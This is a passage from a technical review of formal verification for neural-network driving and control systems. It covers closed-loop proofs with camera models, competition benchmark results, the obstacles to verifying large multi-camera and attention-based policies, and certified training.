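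The bound also compares each network with its own steering in clear conditions instead of with the lane centre. This may be why the arterial network passed in low sun, where the car used its entire margin, and failed at night, where it drove much closer to the centre.

Ghalan and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and restrict their claims to two simulated roads, one camera and a network that only steers. The results may not carry over to other roads. They trained 16 more networks for the arterial road, and none passed a stricter driving test. After ruling out network size, image resolution and chance, they attribute the difficulty to the road, which has tighter bends than the highway. They also stress that a bound within the limit is only one part of a safety argument and does not amount to approval for road use.

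### Which image does each state produce?

The images in the lap study come from fixed camera positions. Once a steering error moves the car, the camera takes a different image, and the network's response to that image determines where the car goes next. A closed-loop proof has to follow this process. If P(x) is the image that the camera takes in state x, C is the steering network and f describes the car's motion, the next state is

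$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, C(P(x_t))).$$

The verifier has the steering network C as a list of weights and the vehicle dynamics f as a set of equations. It has no formula for P, the mapping from the vehicle's state to the camera image, which depends on the scenery, the light and the lens. Researchers have replaced P in several ways, and each proof applies to the real vehicle only as far as the replacement is accurate.

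### A generator in place of the camera

One option is to train a network to generate the images the camera would produce. Katz and colleagues did this in 2021 for an aircraft that taxis by camera. Their generator takes the aircraft's state and a few random latent variables, which account for variation between images taken in the same state. As in the cGAN benchmark, the verifier analyses the generator and the controller as one network. The LinearizeNN benchmark in the verification competition uses this taxiing controller.

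The proof covers the aircraft with the generator as its camera. Applying it to the real camera assumes that, for every state, the generator can produce every image the real camera could take, or at least one that leads to the same command.

The latent variables make this proof difficult because nobody knows which of their values correspond to real images, so the verifier has to allow a wide range. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore leave them out in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their deterministic world model generates exactly one image for each state. It is trained so that this image matches the real one, especially in the pixels that influence the controller, and so that the controller gives nearly the same command on both images.

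One study compared a deterministic model with a generator that has latent variables, using three simple control tasks and a car in CARLA that brakes for a stopped vehicle. The car starts 6 to 8 metres from the vehicle at about 6 metres per second. Over the next two seconds, it must avoid a collision and end up at most 3.5 metres from the vehicle. The computed range for the safety margin was on average 0.48 metres wide with the deterministic model and 1.83 metres wide with the generator. Across all four tasks, the deterministic model gave a range 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

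The generated image also adds computation, because it is a layer of 96 by 96 pixels in the middle of the combined network. CROWN carries bounds backwards from every neuron in such a layer. Geng and colleagues use a mixed method that pushes bounds forward through the hidden layers and goes backwards only from the output. Their method takes one to two seconds for each set of starting states, while CROWN takes 50 to 100. CROWN's bounds are tighter, but a proof may need thousands of runs.

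The verifier often has to cut the starting set into smaller boxes. When a controller balances a pole on a cart, the cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up, but it changes where the cart appears in the next images and therefore affects later commands. Geng and colleagues simulate both halves of each possible cut and choose the cut that changes the controller's commands most. At their 800-second time limit, 8% of the starting set was still undecided, compared with 22% when they halved every dimension. The proof covers only 20 control steps, or 0.4 seconds.

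Removing the latent variables also narrows the claim, because a proof with exactly one image per state does not cover a change in the light or a different vehicle ahead. The proof also depends on how well the model imitates the camera, which Geng and colleagues measured on samples. On the braking task, the brake commands for a generated image and the corresponding real one differed by 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

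As with other generators, an error bound that held for every state would close the gap, but an average over test images doesn't provide one. Here the bound would only have to cover a single command, so including it would loosen the analysis much less than adding a pixel box would.

### A geometric model of the camera

If the scene is simple enough, an engineer can write P directly. The tool NNLander-VeriF derives the possible images from a range of camera positions, but it handles only a rotation combined with a translation. Estornell and colleagues allow each object in the image to move separately, as in the earlier example of the cart and the pole.

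One of their examples is a robot arm with two links, whose joint angles are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The image of the first link rotates by $\theta_1$. The second link hangs from the end of the first, so its image rotates by $\theta_2$ and shifts by

$$(r\cos\theta_1,\; r\sin\theta_1),$$

where r is the length of the first link in pixels. A mask records which pixels belong to each link, so that the verifier can layer them over the background in the right order.

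This approach assumes that the image consists of known parts that move in known ways. Under that assumption, Estornell and colleagues prove that the computed set contains every state the system can reach. The assumption holds by construction for a simple simulator. Geng and colleagues consider geometric bounds suitable for structured scenes such as runways and marked lanes, but much less suitable for unstructured surroundings.

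### Working backwards from the tolerable error

In many vehicles, a perception network uses the camera image only to estimate where the car is in its lane, and a conventional controller chooses the steering angle from that estimate. For such systems, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, don't model the image and instead calculate how wrong the estimate may be before the car becomes unsafe.

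Their main example is a simulated electric car that uses the lane detection network LaneNet. LaneNet and some further image processing produce two numbers, the distance d from the lane centre and the heading error ψ. At speed v, the controller steers by the angle

$$\psi + \arctan\left(\frac{Kd}{v}\right),$$

where K is a fixed setting, up to the limit of the steering.

Hsieh and colleagues divide the possible positions and headings into up to 160 cells. For each cell, they collect at least 300 simulated images and fit a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's typical estimate, including systematic errors, from the true values. An optimisation solver then looks for the estimate closest to the prediction among those that would make the car's tracking error grow. Any closer estimate is safe, so this smallest distance is the radius of a disc of tolerable estimates.

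Hsieh and colleagues assume that LaneNet's estimate always falls inside the disc for the current cell. If it does, the tracking error never increases and the car stays in its lane. They confirmed this implication by running CBMC, a program checker, on C code for the controller and the car's motion.

Hsieh and colleagues didn't prove the assumption, but they measured how often it holds in simulation. In several of the smallest cells, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates fell inside the disc, but near the centre of the lane hardly any did. When the tracking error is almost zero, nearly any perception error increases it, so the tolerable disc shrinks to almost nothing. They consider this less of a problem because the car is already well positioned. The formal proof still doesn't cover those states, and covering them would need a weaker requirement, such as staying within a small distance of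 the centre.

The results improved with smaller cells and with fewer kinds of road in the test. A farm robot that drives between rows of crops showed the same pattern. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as the probability that the vehicle is safe. They sampled positions and conditions evenly in a simulator, and nobody knows how those samples compare with those a vehicle encounters on a real road.

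## Why large driving policies are out of reach

The networks verified in the lap study take input from one camera and output one steering command. Current driving policies take input from several cameras, use earlier frames and output a planned path, and none of the proofs described so far covers such a network. Exact verification takes too long, fast bounds are too loose, and it is hard to specify what a correct path is. The number of parameters explains little of this difficulty, and faster computers mainly help with the running time.

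### From one steering command to a planned path

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how driving policies have changed since DAVE-2. The table lists some of the systems it describes.

| Policy | Year | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 (PilotNet) | 2016 | One front camera | Steering |
| UniAD | 2023 | Several cameras | Path |
| VADv2 | 2024 | Several cameras | Probabilities over possible plans |
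| DriveTransformer | 2025 | Several cameras | Path |
| SimLingo | 2025 | Camera images and language | Action or path |
| EMMA | 2025 | Camera images, route and text prompts | Plan written as text |

Designers prefer policies that output a path rather than direct steering commands, partly because a separate program can check whether the path would cause a collision or leave the road. Many of these policies also use transformers, which process images very differently from DAVE-2's convolutions.

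One of the datasets in the survey, WOD-E2E, has images from eight cameras. Even when shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels each, eight images contain 1.2 million values. A policy that also reads the previous three frames from each camera has 4.8 million input values.

### Parameter counts are misleading

The 2025 verification competition included networks of very different sizes. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

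| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| cGAN | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

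The competition's tables don't separate timeouts from other failures, so the last column includes both.

The smallest networks have the largest share of unsolved problems. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. Many of their weights are also zero, because each fully connected network combines several separate computations.

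VGG-16 has no unsolved problems despite its 150,528 inputs, but its properties range from changing one pixel to changing all of them. Changing one pixel affects only a 3 by 3 patch in each of the first layer's 64 channels, or 576 of its 3.2 million neurons. The layer's other neurons keep fixed values, so the verifier doesn't have to bound them. nnenum proved 14 of the properties without a GPU. The benchmark's description doesn't include how much each value may change, which matters as much as how many values change.

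The shares of solved problems aren't directly comparable across benchmarks, because for the last three rows the α,β-CROWN team removed the problems that a quick CROWN analysis could already prove. A random image would therefore be easier to verify, on average, than the ones that remain.

Still, the pattern holds across all 16 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of their 2,699 problems, and the 124 it missed all involve image classifiers: 71 from CIFAR-100, 27 from a benchmark named after CORA, 25 from TinyImageNet and one from MetaRoom.

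NNV reported 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, far more than α,β-CROWN. But 19 of those proofs turned out to be wrong when the organisers allowed for small rounding differences in checking counterexamples. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains both the high count and the errors.

### The memory needed for one layer

Linear bound propagation stores coefficients that show how each neuron depends on an earlier layer or on the input. In the first convolution of VGG-16, there are 64 channels of 224 by 224 neurons, about 3.2 million in total. A full table of how each of them depends on each input value would have

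$$3{,}211{,}264 \times 150{,}528 \approx 4.8 \times 10^{11}$$

entries. At four bytes each, that is about 1.9 terabytes, or 80 times the memory of the competition's 24-gigabyte GPU.

Nearly all of these entries are zero. Each neuron in the first convolution reads a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has only 27 non-zero coefficients. Storing just those takes about 350 megabytes. All neurons in a channel use the same 27 weights, so the verifier can instead store only the layer's 1,728 weights and apply the convolution without writing out a table.

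This saving shrinks in deeper layers, where each neuron depends on a larger part of the image. For a neuron in the tenth convolution, that part measures 92 by 92 pixels. When the verifier carries the neuron's bound backwards and reaches the output of the first convolution, it needs up to

$$90 \times 90 \times 64 = 518{,}400$$

coefficients, or about 2 megabytes. The tenth convolution has 401,408 neurons, so handling all of them at once would take up to 830 gigabytes. The verifier can't share coefficients between positions any more either, because the ReLUs along the way have different bounds in different parts of the image.

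The usual solution is to process the neurons in batches and discard each batch's coefficients once its bounds are known. A 24-gigabyte GPU could hold the coefficients for at most about 11,500 of these neurons at a time, so the layer would need at least 35 batches.

Batching reduces memory use but not the amount of arithmetic. Carrying one neuron of the tenth convolution back to the input takes about 1.1 billion multiplications. The whole layer takes about $4.3 \times 10^{14}$, about the same number as 28,000 full runs of VGG-16. Optimising the slopes or splitting into cases then repeats much of this work.

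A verifier can avoid some of this computation by skipping neurons whose sign a quick interval analysis has already determined, as GPUPoly does. This works best when the disturbance is small or affects few pixels. With a larger disturbance, more neurons are unstable, meaning the quick analysis can't determine their sign, and the verifier has to compute their bounds with the full analysis.

A driving policy with several cameras can lose the benefit of small patches altogether. Once a layer combines information from all cameras, each of its neurons may depend on every pixel in every image. A single neuron then needs 1.2 million input coefficients for eight small images, and the coefficients for the layers in between can take far more memory.

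### More inputs and more layers

For a pixel box, the last step of linear bound propagation adds $\varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$ to the output's upper bound. Suppose the coefficients $a_i$ have an average absolute value of 0.001 and each input can change by one brightness step, so $\varepsilon = 1/255$. This term then adds 0.59 to the bound for 150,528 inputs and 19 for 4.8 million.

If the network were linear, this increase would be real, since some disturbed image would produce exactly that output. A network with more inputs often has smaller coefficients, so the effect may be smaller than in this example. But a disturbance within a pixel box can combine tiny effects from every pixel of every camera, and a tighter bound can't remove output changes that such a disturbance would actually cause.

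Depth also makes the bounds looser. If every layer made the computed range 1.5 times wider than it should be, the range would be 7.6 times too wide after five layers and more than 650 times too wide after 16, the number of layers with weights in VGG-16. Backward substitution reduces this growth because it doesn't replace the values at each layer with separate ranges. It can't prevent the growth entirely, because wider ranges also make more neurons unstable. This fits the wider bounds that Ghalan and colleagues found for a deeper network in the lap study.

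Only one benchmark in the 2025 competition, from Collins Aerospace, had as many inputs as eight small camera images. It had 1.2 million inputs but only 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both solved all six of its problems, in every case by finding a counterexample. An attack can find a counterexample by running the network forwards, without bounding all of its neurons, so these results are not evidence that a verifier could prove a property of a network this size.

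### Attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. It then uses attention to mix information between tokens. From each token i, the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are also lists of numbers. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the steps are

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j p_{ij} v_j.$$

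The score $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant token j is to token i. The middle formula, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is a weighted average of the values.

A convolution multiplies varying inputs by fixed weights, so a linear bound can represent it exactly. In attention, both factors vary, first when the network multiplies queries by keys and again when it multiplies weights by values. If two factors have ranges of widths $w_1$ and $w_2$, the standard linear bounds on their product can be off by

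$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{4}.$$

Suppose queries and keys have 16 entries, each with a range of width 0.2. The error is then at most 0.01 per product and 0.16 for the whole score. If the ranges are ten times as wide, the error in the score can reach 16. Bounds on attention that are good for a very small disturbance can therefore become useless when the disturbance is moderately larger.

Softmax can turn loose bounds on attention scores into nearly useless bounds on attention weights. With two tokens whose scores differ by at most 0.2, each weight is between 0.45 and 0.55. If the verifier can only establish that the scores differ by at most 4, each weight could be anything from 0.02 to 0.98.

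Bounding each weight separately also discards the constraint that the weights add up to 1. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average is always 10, but the verifier computes an output range of 9 to 11 in the first case and 0.4 to 19.6 in the second.

The competition's vision transformers are small for this reason. The α,β-CROWN team gave them only two or three layers, with three sets of attention weights per layer. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The resulting networks correctly classify only 60% and 62% of undisturbed CIFAR-10 images.

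Even so, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem and a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. Attention also makes it harder to write a correct verifier. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou was unsound on this benchmark. Its optimisation solver could report that no counterexample existed for problems where one was expected.

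A driving policy would need to compute attention over many more pairs of patches than these networks do. The two benchmark networks divide a CIFAR-10 image into 4 or 16 patches, so each set of attention weights covers 16 or 256 pairs. Eight images of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, have 1,568 patches and about 2.5 million pairs. Some policies reduce this number, as DriveTransformer does by using a sparse set of tokens.

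Attention is less of a problem when few inputs vary. The cGAN benchmark also includes vision transformers, and its networks have up to 68 million parameters, but three tools solved all 21 problems, in which only five inputs vary, each over a small range. A proof about a large driving policy therefore looks more realistic for a disturbance such as fog, described by one number, than for independent changes to every pixel. The verifier would still have to compute bounds through many more layers, and probably split the range of fog strengths into very small pieces.

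### Running out of time

An exact verifier can remove looseness by splitting unstable neurons into cases, but in a large network it may have to split a very large number of them. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs. If a disturbance made 1% of them unstable, 136,000 neurons would be unstable, while the benchmark cruise controller has 100 neurons in total. Not every unstable neuron needs splitting, but the verification problem is NP-complete, so probably no method avoids exponential growth on every network.

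A much longer time limit would allow only a little more splitting. The vision transformer problems had a limit of 100 seconds. A full day is 864 times as long, but if each split doubles the number of cases, the extra time allows fewer than ten more levels of splitting. A computer 864 times as fast would give the same gain. Those levels would be enough for problems that α,β-CROWN nearly solved, but not for a network with thousands more neurons to split.

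Attention cannot be split into a finite number of linear cases, as a ReLU can be split into two. A verifier can instead divide a curve or product into shorter ranges, as α,β-CROWN does, but it can then prove a requirement only if the requirement holds with some margin, as with tanh.

### What should the path satisfy?

Even if we had a verifier fast and precise enough for a large driving policy, we would have to give it a set of acceptable paths.

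A path may consist of six points, each with a distance ahead $x_k$ and a sideways position $y_k$. On a straight road, staying in the lane can mean

$$-0.668 \le y_k \le 0.668 \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, 6,$$

using the margin from the lap study. A verifier can check these twelve inequalities one by one, much like bounds on a steering angle. So having several outputs isn't a serious obstacle in itself. A simplified version of the object detector YOLO, for instance, returns 21,125 numbers for each image. Its benchmark requires at least one predicted box to keep identifying the object, and α,β-CROWN solved 61 of the 72 problems.

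The policy's correct behavior around other people is harder to specify. Guan and colleagues give the example of a turn across traffic, where a car may wait, creep forward or go, depending on subtle cues. A recorded path is only one driver's choice, so a small tolerance around it would reject other safe paths, and a larger tolerance could accept unsafe ones.

Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, and the car can safely pass 1.5 metres to its left or right. We might accept any path whose sideways position is at least 1 metre or at most −1 metre as the car passes the obstacle. If the policy goes left for one image in a pixel box and right for another, and its output changes continuously with the image, then for some image in between it returns a sideways position of 0 and drives into the obstacle. The policy therefore fails the requirement on that box, even though both original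 choices were safe.

A policy can avoid these middle paths by producing several candidates and selecting the one with the highest score. The verifier then has to prove that every candidate that could be selected is safe. This property can be specified, but the verifier has to analyze the scores and paths together, which creates more cases to check. For a policy like EMMA, which returns its plan as text, the verifier would also need a rule for turning that text into motion.

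Safety also depends on things the policy doesn't output. An engineer can mark a pedestrian's position in a recorded image and require the policy's path to stay at least a metre away. Whether that distance is enough depends on where the pedestrian walks next, so the proof also needs an assumption about the pedestrian's movement.

Even researchers who test driving policies without trying to prove anything disagree about how to score them. According to Guan and colleagues, the distance from a recorded path is easy to measure but doesn't show whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes. Newer tests use simulation, rare events or ratings by people. People's preferences between paths help compare policies, but someone would have to turn them into precise conditions before a verifier could check them.

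Current file formats for writing requirements add a smaller, practical problem. The 2025 competition used VNN-LIB, a standard format that couldn't express trigonometric functions, so one team had to build a power grid's equations into the network. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a new version in December 2025. A more expressive format makes known requirements easier to write, but engineers still have to decide what to require.

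### Will the gap close?

There is a good case for optimism. The first attempts at the ACAS Xu problems took up to several days each, and the fastest tools now need a second or two for a typical proof. The competition added VGG-16 to test tools on larger networks, and by 2025 α,β-CROWN could solve every problem in that benchmark. Other tools have also improved their rankings quickly:

| Tool | Place in 2024 | Place in 2025 | Score in 2025, out of 1,600 | Problems solved in 2025, out of 2,699 |
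|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 740.3 | 1,596 |

The table leaves out SobolBox, which came seventh in 2025. It samples inputs instead of computing sound bounds, and gave 55 wrong or unsupported answers. Every benchmark counts equally toward the score, so NNV ranks above nnenum despite solving fewer problems.

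Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on branch and bound combined with linear bounds computed on a GPU. α,β-CROWN won every competition from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues. Teams can now build on an approach that works, but they inherit its weaknesses, including loose bounds on deep networks.

The competition is a poor measure of progress from year to year because its benchmarks change. The main track had 12 benchmarks in 2024 and 16 in 2025. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invited new benchmarks and scheduled another vote on which to include. Kaulen and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks specifically for tracking progress.

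Results on fixed networks are more informative. The table lists the oldest and newest methods from Zhou and colleagues' comparison on image classifiers and shows how much of the older method's gap to the upper limit the newer one closed.

| Network | β-CROWN (2021) | BICCOS with Clip-and-Verify (2025) | Upper limit | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% | 91% |
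| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 83.3% | 88.9% | 100% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 25% |

Over four years, better algorithms nearly closed the gap on the MNIST network but closed only a quarter of it on CNN-B-Adv. The true gaps may be smaller, because some of the remaining images could have counterexamples that nobody has found. But these networks take tiny images, and progress on them has been gradual, so there is little reason to expect a sudden jump to networks with millions of inputs.

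The competition offered the same choice of machines in 2024 and 2025, so its results don't show how much better hardware would help. More memory would allow larger batches and faster GPUs would allow more splits, but neither would tighten the linear bounds computed in a single pass.

Driving policies have also moved on to language models and several cameras, while the networks in the vision transformer benchmark, which dates from 2023, still had only two or three layers in 2025. VNN-COMP's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, has the programme for a January 2026 session, which gives models that combine vision, language and action as a reason why verification matters. The 2025 competition had no benchmark of this kind.

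A faster verifier also can't prove a false claim. One benchmark tests whether networks that recognise road signs withstand changes of 1 to 15 (presumably 8-bit brightness steps) to every pixel value. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the 45 properties and proved none. Neurify's results on the reduced DAVE-2 network were similar at the larger radii. If a large driving policy is equally sensitive, better algorithms and hardware will find its counterexamples sooner, but proving robustness will require a different network.

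## Training networks to be verifiable, and settling for weaker guarantees

To make verification easier, engineers can train the network so that its computed bounds are tight, make it smaller, or verify it in parts. If a worst-case proof is still too hard, they can accept a statistical guarantee or prove the safety of a small component that can overrule the network.

### Training on a computed bound

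Ordinary training reduces a network's error on recorded inputs, while certified training reduces the largest error that a quick verifier can't rule out near those inputs. In each step of certified training, interval analysis bounds the network's output over a box around the input, and the loss is the largest error these bounds allow.

If the right command is t and the computed bounds are $\underline{f}$ and $\overline{f}$, the worst squared error is

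$$\max\left\{(\underline{f}-t)^2,\ (\overline{f}-t)^2\right\}.$$

Suppose both measurements of the two-input controller lie between −1 and 1, and the right command at the centre of that box is 0. Box analysis gives an output range of 0 to 4, so the loss is 16. The true maximum output is 2, which would give a loss of 4.

For a discrete advisory, let $m_i$ be the computed lower bound on how far the correct advisory's score exceeds score i. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, then becomes

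$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

With one alternative advisory, a guaranteed margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, while a lower bound of −2 gives 2.13.

Training on this loss from the start is unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how the original interval method deals with this. It enlarges the box gradually over hundreds of passes through the data, and it mixes two losses:

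$$\kappa\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{bound}}.$$

The weight κ falls from 1 to 0 as the box grows.

A small example shows why such training makes a network easier to verify. Suppose two hidden neurons both return the measurement x, and the next layer computes $3h_1 - 2h_2$. The command is x, but box analysis treats the neurons as independent and returns a range five times too wide. The layer $0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2$ gives the same command with an exact range. Both layers have the same ordinary loss, but the second has a lower interval loss, so only training with the interval loss favors it.

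Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the worst input that an attack can find. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but their computed bounds can remain too wide for a proof. Several recent methods therefore combine the two. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{bound}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}.$$

SABR, another of these methods, runs interval analysis on a smaller box around the input that the attack found. Its bounds are unsound because they don't cover the whole perturbation set, but that is acceptable during training because a sound verifier provides the proof afterwards. Interval bounds remain at the core of all recent leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

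### Training on zonotopes

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, train on the whole output set instead of its worst point. They pass a zonotope through the network and obtain an output zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G. The loss is

$$(1-\tau)\,L(c) + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2},$$

where n is the number of outputs. The first term measures the error at the centre, and the second measures the size of the set. The setting τ controls the balance between them.

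For the two-input controller, the output zonotope was $1 + e_1 + 0.5e_3 + 0.5e_4$, which has centre 1 and size $\sqrt{1 + 0.25 + 0.25} \approx 1.22$. The size term shrinks each generator in proportion to its length, which pulls all outputs towards the centre.

This training takes more computation than interval training because every step has to process all the generators. A controller with four inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two tanh outputs can have up to 134 generators, so a training step can take over a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary one, which is practical for such a small network.

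### Two controllers for one task

The clearest evidence that training helps with closed-loop proofs comes from two controllers in the 2026 ARCH competition. A simplified robot starts at rest within 0.1 of the point (3, 3) in each direction. It must avoid a square obstacle and be inside a goal square around the origin after six seconds. The controller reads the robot's position, heading and speed, and issues a new command every 0.2 seconds.

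Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The benchmark's designers trained one with standard reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour in simulation, and the other with the set-based method, adapted to reinforcement learning. The table shows the results that Sasaki and colleagues report.

| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
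| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 135 s, 640 boxes | Proved in 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result reported | Proved in 33 s, 225 boxes |

The networks are the same size, so the difference comes from their weights. CORA was about 180 times as fast on the second controller as on the first, where it had to split the starting set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach was six times as fast on the second. CORA may benefit most because its developers also invented set-based training, and both the tool and the training method use zonotopes. immrax again assumed continuous feedback, so its proof concerns a slightly different system.

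This is only one pair of networks on one task. The benchmark checks only whether the robot meets the requirement, so we can't tell whether the second controller is worse in other ways, such as taking a less direct route.

### The price in accuracy

Certified training can make a network perform worse. In the two-input example, the interval loss penalises a bound of 4, a command the controller never gives. Training usually lowers that bound by reducing some weights, which can also change commands that were correct.

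Koller and colleagues measured this effect on six-layer image classifiers. They counted an image as proved only if a single zonotope pass, without splitting, showed that the network is robust at that image. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Correct, undisturbed | Correct under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | TRADES | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0% |
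| MNIST, 0.1 | Interval | 97.8% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Set-based | 98.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TRADES | 83.0% | 67.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval | 46.5% | 42.1% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 54.2% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Set-based | 63.9% | 55.2% | 37.8% |

On MNIST, training for provable robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy is 19 points lower with set-based training than with TRADES, and 36 points lower with interval training. A verifier that splits into cases could prove more, especially for SABR. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 kinds of object, set-based training reached 16.7% ordinary accuracy, and the quick verifier proved almost nothing.

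Comparisons like this depend heavily on training settings, which researchers often choose by hand. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos therefore ran an automatic search with 300 trials for each method and benchmark, and compared the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and proven robustness. For CIFAR-10, they considered only networks with at least 60% ordinary accuracy and 40% proven robustness at a radius of 2/255, and at least 40% and 25% at a radius of 8/255. By comparison, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can reach well above 90% accuracy.

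Better settings alone raised the ordinary accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method, by nearly 6% and improved both of MTL-IBP's results on Tiny ImageNet by about 2%. But at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, the older methods were about as good as the newer ones, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled.

Even these results are probably too optimistic, because the settings for the main experiments were chosen using the test images, as is usual in the field. For CIFAR-10, choosing the settings using separate images always gave worse results on the test images.

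Exact verification is still slow after certified training. Checking the selected MTL-IBP networks for the smaller CIFAR-10 radius took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the ranking of the best networks unchanged.

### Why looser bounds often train better

Interval training often gives better results than training with DeepZ or CROWN, although those two methods usually give tighter bounds on an ordinarily trained network. This is surprising because tighter bounds penalise fewer commands that the network can't give, so one would expect them to produce better networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) calls this the paradox of certified training.

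The likely explanation is that training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes earlier work showing that tighter bounds often produce losses with sudden jumps and many poor local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck.

DeepPoly's area rule, for example, can make the loss jump when the network barely changes. Suppose training adds a small constant b to both ReLU inputs of the two-input controller, so that each ranges from −2 + b to 2 + b. If b is −0.01, the rule chooses slope 0 for both lower lines, and the lower bound on the command is 0. If b is 0.01, the rule chooses slope 1, and the lower bound falls to −1.98. The interval bounds differ by only a few hundredths between the two cases.

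The paradox doesn't always hold. Koller and colleagues used a set-based loss on MNIST and proved robustness for 96.1% of images when they trained with zonotopes, compared with 95.4% when they trained with boxes. Ordinary accuracy was also higher with zonotopes. Their loss directly penalizes large output sets, which may avoid part of the problem, but their poor results on Tiny ImageNet suggest it doesn't solve the problem for harder tasks.

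### Shrinking the network first

If a trained network is too large to verify, engineers can train a smaller one to imitate it, as Shriver and colleagues did with the steering networks described earlier. Their tool can remove layers, reduce the number of neurons in a layer, and remove the shortcut connections of residual blocks.

A proof about the smaller network g applies to the original network f only with a bound on their difference. Suppose that

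$$|f(x') - g(x')| \le \eta$$

for every input x′ in the perturbation set. If g's command changes by at most δ over the set, f's command changes by at most δ + 2η. For example, if δ is 0.1 and η is 0.05, the original meets a tolerance of 0.2.

An average error doesn't provide this bound. Two networks that differ by 9 on one image in 10,000 and agree on the rest have a mean squared difference of only about 0.008. Shriver and colleagues measured the same figure for a reduced DAVE-2 with 74,045 neurons. To prove a value for η, a verifier would have to analyse both networks together, including the original, which was too large to verify.

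Some reductions are exact. If a ReLU's input is always negative over the perturbation set, one can delete the neuron. If all ReLUs in a layer always have positive inputs, that layer and the next combine into a single affine layer. The reduced network gives the same commands on that set, so η is zero and the proof carries over, but the unstable neurons remain.

### Verifying the parts separately

Another approach, called assume-guarantee reasoning, is to prove a contract for each part of the system. A contract states what the part guarantees if its inputs meet some assumption.

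The simplified car from the section on feedback loops needs two contracts. Its speed differs from the set speed by e, and its controller should command roughly −e.

- **Controller**: if |e| is at most r, the command is within δ of −e.
- **Car**: if |e| is at most r and the command is within δ of −e, then after one control period |e| is at most 0.9r + 0.1δ.

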